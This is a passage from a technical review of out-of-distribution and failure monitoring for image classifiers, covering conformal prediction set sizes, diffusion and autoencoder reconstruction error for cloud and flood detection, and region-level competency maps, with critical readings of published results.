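The SpIRIT team discovered the failure because they could compare the detector's outputs with weather data. For many tasks, such as telling crops apart, no such outside source exists, and the operator has only the model's outputs.

The simplest check is how often the model gives each answer. SpIRIT's original detector labelled 16% of the images cloudy, although 76% of its training tiles were cloudy. That difference should have looked suspicious, but the rate would also fall if the satellite started photographing deserts, and a detector stuck on "cloudy" could go unnoticed over a cloudy region.

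*Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2024) proposes monitoring the number of classes a model returns under conformal prediction. In this method, a classifier returns a set of classes instead of a single one, and the set is large enough to contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

To build the sets, they first run the trained classifier on labelled calibration images that it did not train on. For each image, they list the classes from most to least confident and add up the confidences until they reach the true class. The total is that image's score. With $N$ calibration images and an allowed error rate $\epsilon$, they sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil(1-\epsilon)(N+1)\rceil$ from the bottom as the threshold $Q$. For a new image, they again add up classes from the top, this time until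 the total reaches $Q$, and return those classes as the set $C(X)$. The true class $Y$ then satisfies

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

Suppose $Q$ is 0.95. If the classifier gives 97% to "forest", the set contains one class, but if noise spreads its confidences to 40%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 3%, it contains four. Sets that are larger on average than during calibration therefore suggest that the classifier is "out of calibration". Checking set sizes requires no labels and little computation.

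Bhattacharjee and Jung tested the idea on EuroSAT, which contains Sentinel-2 images in ten land-use classes, using 3,120 images for calibration. They added three kinds of sensor noise at five levels of severity. The table shows the average set size at an error rate of 10%. The average can fall below 1 because the method sometimes leaves out the last class at random, which can leave a set empty.

| Network | No noise | Mildest Gaussian noise | Strongest Gaussian noise | Strongest impulse noise |
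|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.08 | 3.22 | 6.39 | 6.93 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 1.21 | 1.74 | 1.25 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The signal is clear for ResNet50 but absent for InceptionV3 and DenseNet161, which stay confident in a single class however noisy the picture is. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, had little effect on the networks' uncertainty under noise. Bhattacharjee and Jung conclude that engineers who want this kind of monitor should choose a network that becomes uncertain when its input gets worse. MobileNetV2 is harder to judge because its published figures at error rates of 5% and 20% are almost identical to InceptionV3's, which looks like a copying error.

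The experiment measured whether the sets grew with noise, but not how often the classifiers were wrong, so it can't show whether ResNet50 made many errors or only a few when mild noise tripled its set size. It also left out clouds, new regions and new cameras.

The method would be more limited on SpIRIT's detector, because a set drawn from two classes can't contain more than two. The original detector might still have triggered an alarm, since the two probabilities the team gives as examples, 0.456 and 0.552, are both close to 0.5. But the retrained detector gave a clear image a cloud probability of 1.000, and a mistake like that produces a small set and no alarm.

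### When operating data differ from calibration data

The 90% guarantee holds only if the calibration images and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined images is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but images from a degraded sensor do not, so the guarantee doesn't cover the situation the monitor is meant to detect. Bhattacharjee and Jung use the average set size to detect the change. It would stay near its calibrated value if the images were still exchangeable, so a clear rise means that something has changed. However, a model can also fail without its sets growing.

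Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, had already found that sets contained the true class less often than promised, even on a new test collection built to match the old one. Average set size increased under shift, but it is a poor guide to how often the sets miss the true class. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, set a target of 90% and found that sets contained the true class 50% of the time on drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, and 3% of the time on photographs chosen because a classifier gets them wrong. The average set size was 3.4 in both cases. On satellite images from a standard benchmark of real-world shifts, 87% of sets contained the true class.

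Kasa and colleagues used a simpler rule, which includes every class whose confidence is above a fixed threshold. The cumulative rule that Bhattacharjee and Jung used seems to respond better to shifted images. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) reports that the cumulative rule's sets grew substantially on these images, and so contained the true class more reliably than sets from a variant that penalises large sets.

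No rule of this kind helps if the model becomes more confident as its predictions get worse. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight prediction tasks on supply-chain records before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of prediction sets containing the true class fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points, depending on the task. In the worst cases, the models' entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread their confidence, also fell, meaning they became more confident. Standard tests detected a change in the data on all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to how far the share had fallen. The study used tables of business data, but the image models InceptionV3 and DenseNet161 stayed confident under noise in much the same way.

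An average over many images can also hide failures on a few of them. In one test in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), a tenth of the images were corrupted. Standard conformal prediction sets still met the 90% coverage target overall but fell short on the images where the classifier was unreliable.

Bhattacharjee and Jung let each user decide how large an increase should raise an alarm. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, offer a rule that limits the chance of a false alarm. They rank each new image's entropy against a fixed set of reference images and place an imaginary bet that the ranks have drifted up or down. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the reference images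 are representative, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. After 8,000 clean images, it raised the alarm after a median of 51 heavily corrupted ones, compared with 245 for an earlier method. SpIRIT processed at most 20 images in a run, so 51 would have taken at least three runs. The monitor depends on entropy changing when the images do, so it would probably have missed the noise that left InceptionV3 and DenseNet161 so confident.

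An alarm of this kind means that the images have changed, but the model may still be right. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, slightly brightened some of the pictures given to a classifier and left more than half of them clean. A standard betting monitor quickly raised an alarm over this harmless change. Their own method adjusts to mild changes and raised no alarm until the corruption was severe. But its main test compares the model's predictions with the true labels, which the operator of a satellite like SpIRIT would not have.

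Some labels from the new conditions may be necessary. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that recalibrating on 1,000 labeled images from the new setting restored the guarantee for a classifier of tissue images. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that old labels and unlimited unlabeled new images can't, in general, determine the right threshold for each class. Two situations can produce identical images but need different thresholds because the images belong to different classes in each. Without new labels, operators have to assume something about the shift, such as that the relation between images and labels has stayed the same.

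Han and colleagues also give a formula for the minimum number of labels needed to set a useful threshold. For two classes, a 90% target and 90% confidence in the result, the minimum is 36 randomly chosen images of each class, but SpIRIT's archive had only 33 clear images in total.

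## Finding clouds and floods by reconstruction error

SpIRIT's operators needed labelled images to train the cloud detector and later to repair it. A monitor based on reconstruction error needs no labelled examples of cloud, though someone still has to keep cloud out of its training set. Its developers train a generative model on normal images only, so that it learns to produce similar images. The monitor uses this model to reproduce each new image, then takes the difference between the original and the copy as the anomaly score. A model trained on fields and roads should reproduce a cloud badly.

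The simplest such model is an autoencoder. With $g$ for the part that compresses the image $x$ into a short list of numbers, $h$ for the part that rebuilds it and $n$ for the number of pixel values, the usual score is the mean squared error:

$$s_{\text{AE}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(x_j - h(g(x))_j\big)^2$$

If the list is too long, the network can copy almost anything, including clouds, and if it is too short, the network reconstructs even normal images badly. In *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of anomaly detectors on medical images, cutting the list from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUC from 0.605 to 0.729 on one set of chest X-rays. On a set of brain scans, the AUC was 0.859 with 16 numbers but 0.366 with one, so with one number the healthy scans tended to have larger errors than the abnormal ones.

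### Denoising and ODEED

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. Its denoiser $D_\theta(x,t)$ takes a noisy image $x$ and its noise level $t$ and estimates the clean image. In *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, Le Bellier and Audebert (2024) used such models to find unusual satellite images.

One of their methods, one-step denoising, adds noise of level $t_0$ to the image, removes it in a single pass and compares the result with the original. It averages over several draws of noise $\epsilon$. Without the minus sign that Le Bellier and Audebert use to make high scores mean "normal", the score is

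$$s_{\text{denoise}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,t_0^2 I)}\Big[d\big(D_\theta(x+\epsilon,\,t_0),\,x\big)\Big]$$

where $d$ is a measure of difference between two images. The noise hides detail, which the model has to fill in from what it learned in training. This works only if the noise hides the anomaly too. *MedIAnomaly* reports that ordinary Gaussian noise barely disturbs large, smooth anomalies, so the model copies them along with everything else. A diffusion model using that noise gave the best reconstructions in the comparison and the worst detection overall. A large cloud is also smooth.

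Because the noise is random, the score changes from draw to draw. Le Bellier and Audebert's new method, ODEED (short for "ODE Encoding Decoding"), removes the randomness. It uses an ordinary differential equation (ODE) that comes with every diffusion model of this kind:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x - D_\theta(x,t)}{t}$$

The equation moves the image steadily away from the denoiser's estimate of its clean version. The image becomes noisier along a path that depends only on where it started. ODEED follows the path out to noise level $t_0$ (encoding), follows it back (decoding), and compares the two ends:

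$$x_{t_0} = \text{ODE}_\theta(x,\,0\to t_0), \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ODE}_\theta(x_{t_0},\,t_0\to 0), \qquad s_{\text{ODEED}}(x) = d(x,\hat{x})$$

Le Bellier and Audebert argue that a deterministic score should better reflect whether the image belongs to the training distribution. But an exact solver would return any image, normal or not, to its starting point, because the return path retraces the outward one. The error must therefore come from the numerical solver, which takes only 20 steps in each direction (5 at low noise), and it should be largest where the path bends sharply. So ODEED seems to measure how erratically the denoiser behaves near an image rather than its failure to repair the image.

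### Pixel error and perceptual distance

Both methods require choosing $d$. Suppose a ploughed field has light and dark stripes one pixel wide, and the copy shifts them sideways by one pixel. Every pixel is wrong, so the mean squared error is very large, yet the two pictures look the same to a person.

Perceptual distance is meant to match human judgement better. The common version, LPIPS, comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). As *AEROBLADE* (2024), a study of AI-generated images, describes the calculation, both images go through a network trained to classify photographs, and LPIPS compares the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. With $\phi_l(x)_i$ for the normalised activations at layer $l$ and position $i$, $N_l$ for the number of positions and $w_l$ for learned weights on the channels,

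$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,\hat{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_i \big\lVert w_l \odot \big(\phi_l(x)_i - \phi_l(\hat{x})_i\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The activations respond to edges and textures, so they change little when the stripes shift slightly. However, the network that produces them was trained on everyday photographs, so they may not reflect every difference that matters in overhead images.

### The cloud test and the brightness baseline

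For a first check, Le Bellier and Audebert used a diffusion model that Sanguigni, Czerkawski and colleagues had built to paint over clouds (*Diffusion Models for Earth Observation Use-cases*, 2023). The model was trained on about 8,000 cloud-free RGB patches from Sentinel-2, each 64 by 64 pixels. Patches with more than 10% cloud counted as anomalies. They compared one-step denoising with the average brightness of the patch, a score that requires no training.

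| Score | AUC | Cloudy patches accepted, with 95% of clear ones accepted | Fit with cloud cover ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean brightness | 0.883 | 41.6% | 0.584 |
| Diffusion, pixel error | 0.851 | 29.1% | 0.494 |
| Diffusion, perceptual distance | 0.843 | 29.2% | 0.376 |

When the threshold is set to reject 5% of clear patches, average brightness misses 41.6% of cloudy patches and the diffusion model misses 29.1%. Brightness still has the higher AUC, which covers all thresholds. The gap in AUC is too large to come only from thresholds that reject less than 5% of clear patches, so brightness must do better at some thresholds that reject more. The diffusion model is the better choice at 5%, but an operator who can tolerate more false alarms might do as well with average brightness.

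Le Bellier and Audebert call this a toy problem and take the result as a sign that diffusion scores could help where no simple baseline exists. That is a fairly large extrapolation from a task that an average nearly solves. A model can score well here if it tends to give white things larger errors, even if it hasn't learned what normal land looks like.

Medical imaging has the same problem. *MedIAnomaly* tested raw intensity thresholding on FLAIR brain scans, a type of MRI that makes most tumours bright. Thresholding outlined tumours with a Dice score (the same as F1) of 0.587, ahead of every learned method but one, while a plain autoencoder scored 0.392. *MIRTO* (2026) repeated the comparison with T2 scans, another type of MRI, and every learned model beat thresholding, the reconstruction-based ones by at least 0.28. Thresholding seems to be competitive when the sensor makes the anomaly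 bright.

On satellite pictures it fails over snow, which also misled the random forest on EO-1. *A lightweight deep learning based cloud detection method for Sentinel-2A imagery* (2021) found that snow and cloud have similar colour and texture in the visible and near-infrared bands. *Multi-feature combined cloud and cloud shadow detection in GaoFen-1* (2016) reports that even a detector combining several features averaged only 65% accuracy on cloud over snow and ice. That detector also made false detections over bright water and missed thin cloud. The diffusion model used only visible colours, so it may well have the same trouble, but Le Bellier and Audebert give no results by type of terrain.

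*Semi-Supervised Cloud Detection with Weakly Labeled RGB Aerial Images* (Stuyck, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method for outlining clouds pixel by pixel. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The GAN was trained on 1,250 cloudless pictures, and the method marked as cloud the places where the GAN's copy of an image differed from the original in local brightness, contrast and structure. Its Dice score was 0.70, against 0.68 for a hand-designed method. It found more of the cloud (77% against 65%), but its precision was lower (78% against 91%). It also marked some rivers as cloud, apparently because the training set had too few of them. Rivers are harmless to any downstream model that can handle them, but this kind of monitor would reject them anyway.

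### Floods in Germany and Louisiana

The main experiments used SpaceNet 8, a collection of satellite pictures of the same places before and after floods in Germany and eastern Louisiana. Le Bellier and Audebert cut the pictures into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, which gave 5,864 pairs for Germany and 17,660 for Louisiana. They trained one diffusion model and one autoencoder per region, using only pictures from before the flood.

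They then tried three definitions of "anomalous": any picture taken after the flood, any picture with a visibly flooded road or building, and any picture from the other region. The table gives the AUC for Germany and then Louisiana.

| Score | After the flood | Visible flooding | Other region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, pixel | 0.284 / 0.263 | 0.579 / 0.685 | 0.849 / 0.283 |
| Autoencoder, perceptual | 0.211 / 0.275 | 0.556 / 0.695 | 0.752 / 0.414 |
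| One-step, pixel | 0.288 / 0.422 | 0.685 / 0.734 | 0.863 / 0.335 |
| One-step, perceptual | 0.745 / 0.909 | 0.605 / 0.768 | 0.796 / 0.821 |
| ODEED, pixel | 0.656 / 0.690 | 0.836 / 0.869 | 0.412 / 0.609 |
| ODEED, perceptual | 0.879 / 0.945 | 0.753 / 0.641 | 0.543 / 0.683 |

ODEED did best on both flood tasks, but with different distances. Perceptual distance worked better for separating images taken before a flood from those taken after, and pixel error worked better for finding visible flooding. Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that the before and after images differ in their overall look, while a flood is a local change that barely affects the perceptual distance. This is plausible, but both distances average over the whole patch, so the dilution of a local change can't alone explain why pixel error worked better for visible flooding.

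The AUC of 0.945 for "after the flood" is more impressive than the other result but less useful, because it may largely reflect differences between the days on which the two pictures of a place were taken. The light is different, perhaps the season too, and a patch taken after the flood need not contain any water. Mean brightness would have been a natural check, but Le Bellier and Audebert used that baseline only for clouds.

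The visible-flooding test is closer to what a disaster agency wants, but it seems to have been very small. With 95% of the normal patches accepted, ODEED with pixel error also accepted 33.3% of the flooded patches in Germany and 42.9% in Louisiana. Except for those of one autoencoder variant, all the published rates for this test are multiples of 1/15 for Germany and 1/35 for Louisiana, which suggests 15 and 35 flooded patches. ODEED would then have missed 5 in Germany and 15 in Louisiana. The labels also count a flooded field as normal if it has no road or building, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct detections of flooding.

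The operator also has to choose the noise level $t_0$. Le Bellier and Audebert tuned it on a validation set and found that the best value depended on both the task and the distance. With pixel error, low noise suited visible flooding and medium noise suited the before-and-after task. With perceptual distance, the reverse was true. An operator who doesn't know what kind of anomaly to expect can't make these choices well. *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Moradi, 2025) lists this difficulty among the main drawbacks of diffusion reconstruction, along with its heavy computation and its tendency to replace a subtle pattern with a different normal one.

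### How a model can reproduce anomalies better than normal images

The autoencoders scored as low as 0.211 on pictures from before and after the floods. That is far below chance, so they were reproducing the unfamiliar pictures better than the familiar ones. One-step denoising with pixel error also reproduced the unfamiliar pictures better.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove a formula that explains how this happens in a diffusion model. Let $E_{\text{norm}}$ be the average error of an ideal denoiser for normal images when it works on normal images, and $E_{\text{anom}}$ the average error of an ideal denoiser for the anomalies when it works on anomalies. Let $M$ be the extra error from using the normal denoiser on the anomalies, which is never negative. The average score of the anomalies minus the average score of the normal images is then

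$$\Delta = \big(E_{\text{anom}} - E_{\text{norm}}\big) + M$$

Detecting anomalies by reconstruction error relies on $M$, but some images are easier to reconstruct than others. If detailed farmland has an error of 10, smooth muddy water would have an error of 4 with a model trained on it, and using the farmland model adds 3, then the water's error is only 7 and it looks more normal than the farmland.

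Javid and colleagues measured these quantities with small photographs of objects as the normal images and pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. The house numbers were so much easier to denoise that $M$ made up only 18% to 51% of the difference, depending on the noise level. The flood images may also have been easier to denoise, either because water has little detail or because haze or flat light made the later pictures smoother. Le Bellier and Audebert don't investigate the cause.

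Autoencoders can also accurately reconstruct some anomalies that are far from all normal data, as Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Suppose every normal data point has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3). An autoencoder can store each point as a single number and restore it perfectly, but it will also restore (1000, 1000) perfectly, although no normal point is anywhere near. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders always have such blind spots. They also found them in a network trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. It reconstructed an artificial image that resembled none of these digits with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on a training image was 8.47. Testing a network on normal images alone can't reveal whether it has a blind spot. The blind spots didn't appear in every training run, and some vanished after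 one pass through the data and came back after the next.

The comparison may also have understated how well the autoencoders can detect anomalies. Le Bellier and Audebert had them encode their input as 512 numbers because that length reproduced the validation images best, but *MedIAnomaly* found only a weak link between good reproduction and good detection.

Reversing a score with an AUC of 0.211 would raise the AUC to 0.789, but the operator would need labelled anomalies to know that the score should be reversed. The same German autoencoder had an AUC above 0.5 on visible flooding, so reversing its score there would have pushed the AUC below 0.5.

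### A new region and a new threshold

ODEED recognised pictures from the other region poorly, with AUCs between 0.412 and 0.683. This could be an advantage in a monitor, since a model that maps German roads may also map American ones. Le Bellier and Audebert suspected that their diffusion models generalised well enough to reproduce pictures of either region, and tested this by swapping the models.

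On pictures from before and after the floods, ODEED with perceptual distance performed nearly as well with the other region's model as with the local one. In Louisiana, its AUC was 0.945 with the local model and 0.946 with the German one. In Germany, it fell from 0.879 with the local model to 0.840 with the Louisiana one. Le Bellier and Audebert call the differences slight, but they were larger for visible flooding, where the AUC with pixel error fell from 0.836 to 0.700 in Germany and from 0.869 to 0.760 in Louisiana.

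The scores changed much more than their ranking when a model was used outside the region it was trained on. The model reconstructed all images less well there, so both normal and anomalous images scored higher, especially at low noise levels. Suppose that in the training region normal patches score around 0.05, flooded ones score around 0.16, and the threshold is 0.10. If moving to another region adds 0.08 to every score, the AUC stays the same, but a typical normal patch now scores 0.13 and is flagged as an anomaly. The published acceptance rates don't show this problem because they use a threshold that accepts 95% of the normal images in each new test set.

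Resetting the threshold for a new region is easier than retraining the model. An operator can collect normal pictures from the region and set the threshold to accept 95% of them, without waiting for a flood. This must be repeated for each region, and perhaps for each season. *MIRTO* reports a similar result for patients. The intensity of FLAIR scans had a higher AUC than one learned model, by 0.018, when the AUC was calculated separately for each patient, but a lower one, by 0.071, when all patients shared one ranking.

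These tests checked only whether a picture was unusual, not whether a downstream model got it wrong. Le Bellier and Audebert had a suitable downstream model, a network that labels roads and buildings, but they used it only to produce rival anomaly scores. Because SpaceNet 8 includes road and building labels, they could have counted the network's errors on flooded patches and checked whether ODEED rejected the patches with errors. The network may not fail on every flooded patch, since a house standing in water may still have a recognisable roof, though a flooded road may be hidden.

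### Newer detectors

Research since ODEED has mostly moved away from using reconstruction error alone. *EigenScore* (2025) measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image, on the grounds that this uncertainty grows when the image is unfamiliar. Moradi's method skips the reconstruction and takes an anomaly map directly from the diffusion model.

Javid and colleagues keep reconstruction error but add a second measurement. Their detector, DUO, nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how strongly the activations inside the denoiser respond. To see why this might help, imagine that normal images form two separate groups and the anomalies lie halfway between them. Under heavy noise, the denoiser can't tell which group an image came from, so it guesses the average of the two, which is exactly where the anomalies are. They come out almost perfectly, but the denoiser's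 hesitation between the groups still shows up as sensitivity to small changes. With $z_R$ for the reconstruction error and $z_J$ for the sensitivity, both standardised on normal images, the combined score is

$$S = \gamma z_R + (1-\gamma) z_J$$

DUO had an average AUC of 0.897 over 12 pairings of standard image collections, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore and 0.817 for the best detector that used only reconstruction. However, DUO scored only 0.544 on one pairing. It sets the weight $\gamma$ without seeing any anomalies and takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre chip. Its main tests used photographs of objects, faces and house numbers, so its value for clouds and floods is unknown.

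Several groups now look for anomalies in satellite images by comparing a place with its own past. Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert (2025), in *Anomaly detection in satellite imagery through temporal inpainting*, trained a network that uses a series of earlier images to predict how the ground should look. On ground ruptures from the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria, it could detect changes about a third as large as the smallest that the RX detector or a comparison with the median image could detect. This method still relies on reconstruction error, but the network can't copy the anomaly from its input, because the earlier images don't contain it. Hiding one part of a single image and predicting it from the rest has the same advantage.

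Other methods compare compressed representations of the images without reconstructing them. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) takes this approach because reconstruction scores can be unreliable, particularly with powerful models. In *On-board Remote-Sensing Foundation Models for Unsupervised Change Detection of Disaster Events*, Ramírez-Gallego (2026) proposes a version for use on board satellites. It compares a general-purpose network's features from consecutive satellite passes and needs no further training.

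## Mapping which parts of an image a model does not know

Le Bellier and Audebert gave each patch of land a single score, averaged over all its pixels. Averaging dilutes small anomalies. The cloud described earlier covered 2% of the picture at ten times the normal score, but raised the average by only 18%. Clean images of towns and of bare fields may well differ by more than that, so a threshold low enough to catch the cloud would also reject many clean images. The monitor could instead cut the image into 100 equal patches and score each one. If the cloud filled two patches, each would score ten times the normal value. If it covered half of each of four patches, each would score 5.5 times normal. Either way, the cloud would stand out and the monitor could locate it.

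More patches also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each clean patch has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, and the patches are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per patch. False alarms matter much less if each one rejects only its own patch, because a clean image then loses one patch in a hundred on average.

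A small patch may also show too little of the scene. Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020), in *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, trained detectors on 32-by-32-pixel image patches of ground that a four-legged robot had safely stepped on. Running such a detector over a whole image produces a map of unfamiliar ground for planning a path. The method that later did best had an AUC of only 0.64 with colour alone. The network couldn't distinguish concrete walls from asphalt streets because their textures are nearly the same up close. Adding depth and the direction each surface faces raised the AUC to 0.95.

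In *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2022) tested how patch size affects anomaly detection in camera frames from robots in tunnels, a factory and corridors. Every autoencoder took a 64-by-64-pixel input, but the team first shrank the 512-pixel frames by different amounts, so that an input covered between 1/64 of the frame and all of it. They averaged the patch scores to get a score for each frame. The table gives the AUC.

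| Area of one patch | Average over three settings | Puddle | Cable on floor | Mist | Tape across the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 1/4 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1/16 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1/64 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Smaller patches made puddles and cables easier to detect but made mist much harder to detect. A small piece of mist is smooth and easy to copy, so its error was lower than that of a normal piece of the factory. Mist dominates the factory test set and accounts for most of the whole-frame model's lead. With quarter-frame patches, the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.89 in the tunnels and barely changed in the corridors (0.74 to 0.73).

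These results only partly support the dilution argument. Averaging over equal-sized patches that cover a frame gives the same number as averaging over the whole frame, so the final averaging step reintroduced the dilution. A monitor has to keep local scores separate to benefit from them. The gains on puddles and cables probably came from detail that was lost when the frame was shrunk.

### The competency score

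Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, start with a score for the whole image and then look for the regions that lower it. They define a classifier's competency on an image $x$ as the probability that its answer $f(x)$ matches the correct one, $\Omega(x)$. Let $D$ be the event that $x$ comes from the training distribution. The model can be right on a familiar image or on an unfamiliar one, so

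$$P(f=\Omega \mid x) = P(f=\Omega,\, D \mid x) + P(f=\Omega,\, \text{not } D \mid x)$$

Probabilities are never negative, so dropping the unfamiliar case leaves a lower bound:

$$P(f=\Omega \mid x) \;\ge\; P(f=\Omega \mid x, D)\; P(D \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the competency score, the probability of being correct given familiar input multiplied by the probability that the input is familiar.

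The bound does not count harmless anomalies, which are unfamiliar images that the model gets right. Suppose an image has a 20% chance of being familiar, and the model is 95% likely to be right if it is. The score is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. If the model is right on half of unfamiliar images, the true probability that it is right is 0.19 + 0.40 = 0.59. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject the model's answer even though it is more likely right than wrong.

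In practice both factors are estimates, so the product can also exceed the true probability. Pohland and Tomlin estimate the chance of a correct answer with a calibrated classifier. For familiarity, they measure the Mahalanobis distance from the image's features to those of each training class. The squared distance has the same form as the RX score, with the network's features in place of pixel values.

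Their later version, in Pohland and Tomlin (2024), *PaRCE*, estimates familiarity from an autoencoder's reconstruction error $\ell(x)$. With $\hat p_c$ for the softmax confidence in class $c$, $\hat p_{\hat c}$ for the highest of these, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ for the mean and standard deviation of the error on familiar images of class $c$, and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the score is

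$$\hat\rho(x) = \hat p_{\hat c}\sum_c \hat p_c\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell(x)-2\mu_c}{\sigma_c}-z\right)\right)$$

They choose the constant $z$ so that the average score on held-out familiar images equals the classifier's accuracy on them. This doesn't ensure that a score of 0.3 on an unfamiliar image means the classifier has a 30% chance of being right.

They tested the score on simulated lunar scenes, German speed-limit signs and pictures of a park. The table compares how well the score and plain softmax confidence separated correct answers on familiar images from wrong answers on familiar images, and from answers on unfamiliar images.

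| AUC | Wrong answers: PaRCE | Wrong answers: softmax | Unfamiliar images: PaRCE | Unfamiliar images: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Speed signs | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Park | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

PaRCE recognises unfamiliar images very well in all three collections, but on the park images it is little better than chance at finding ordinary errors. Temperature-scaled softmax confidence reached 0.87 on that same task. A score that includes the model's confidence can therefore still mostly detect unfamiliarity.

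### Five ways to find the region responsible

The 2024 region study compares five ways of finding the part of an image that lowers the competency score. The simplest, cropping, cuts the image into a grid, scores each cell as if it were a complete image, and identifies the low-scoring cells as the cause.

The other methods divide the image along visible boundaries using the Felzenszwalb algorithm, which groups similar neighbouring pixels and needs no training. Masking keeps one segment, hides everything else and computes the score. Perturbation alters one segment and leaves the rest alone. If blotting out an astronaut makes the score rise, the astronaut was probably lowering it. Cropping and masking can mislead because a fragment of an image, or a mostly blank image, is itself unlike anything in the training data, so a low score may reflect the cropping or masking instead of the content that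 remains.

The gradient method computes how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score and averages the result over each segment, so it needs no blanking. The score must be differentiable, as theirs is.

In the reconstruction method, an autoencoder fills in a hidden segment, and a large difference between its output and the original marks the segment as unfamiliar. As in Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert's method, the network can't copy an anomaly because the anomaly isn't in its input.

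Cropping, masking, perturbation and gradients all use the competency score, so they depend directly on the downstream model. Reconstruction doesn't use the score, but its decoder works from the features the classifier uses for its prediction. It therefore depends on what the classifier extracts from an image, though not on whether the classifier's answer is right. Pohland and Tomlin similarly describe reconstruction as more reliable at finding unfamiliar regions, and gradients as showing more directly what the score depends on.

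### Results on the Moon, road signs and a park

The lunar classifier was trained on scenes of an empty Moon, and its test images added astronauts and buildings. The sign classifier was trained on speed limit signs of 30 km/h and above, and its test images added 20 km/h signs. The park classifier was trained on pictures of forest and grass, and its test images added the area around a pavilion. People marked the unfamiliar pixels by hand. Each cell in the table below gives the share of all pixels labelled correctly, followed by the share of unfamiliar pixels found.

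| Method | Lunar | Speed signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 71.3% / 70.0% | 22.2% / 54.4% | 37.8% / 48.5% |
| Masking | 84.0% / 33.1% | 47.6% / 20.3% | 34.5% / 29.0% |
| Perturbation | 83.5% / 29.7% | 83.8% / 32.2% | 37.7% / 22.5% |
| Gradients | 82.2% / 51.3% | 84.0% / 61.0% | 77.1% / 81.1% |
| Reconstruction | 96.2% / 88.9% | 92.2% / 58.1% | 75.6% / 79.4% |
| Gradients and reconstruction | – | – | 80.1% / 90.3% |
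| Same label for every pixel | about 85% / 0% | about 97% / 0% | about 65% / 100% |

The last row is an estimate from the published rates. By this measure, only reconstruction has clear skill on the lunar scenes. On the signs, a map that marked nothing would have scored higher than reconstruction's 92.2%, because the unseen digit fills only 3 or 4% of a picture. Only 26% of the pixels that reconstruction marked on the signs belonged to the digit.

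The 20 signs are hard because a 2 looks much like a 3, which the classifier had learned. Parts of the background may well have been less familiar than the digit. The gradient method often attributed more of the anomaly to the 0 than to the 2. A monitor for this classifier hardly needs a map, since the classifier has no class for 20 and therefore gets every such sign wrong. The whole-image score, or the classifier's confidence, already separates these signs well.

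In the park, gravel was new to the classifier but looked like the dirt and short grass it had trained on, so both gradients and reconstruction tended to miss it. On the Moon, gradients missed dark objects that blended into shadow. The average of the two methods' maps of the park marked 90.3% of the unfamiliar pixels as unfamiliar, but also 38% of the familiar ones.

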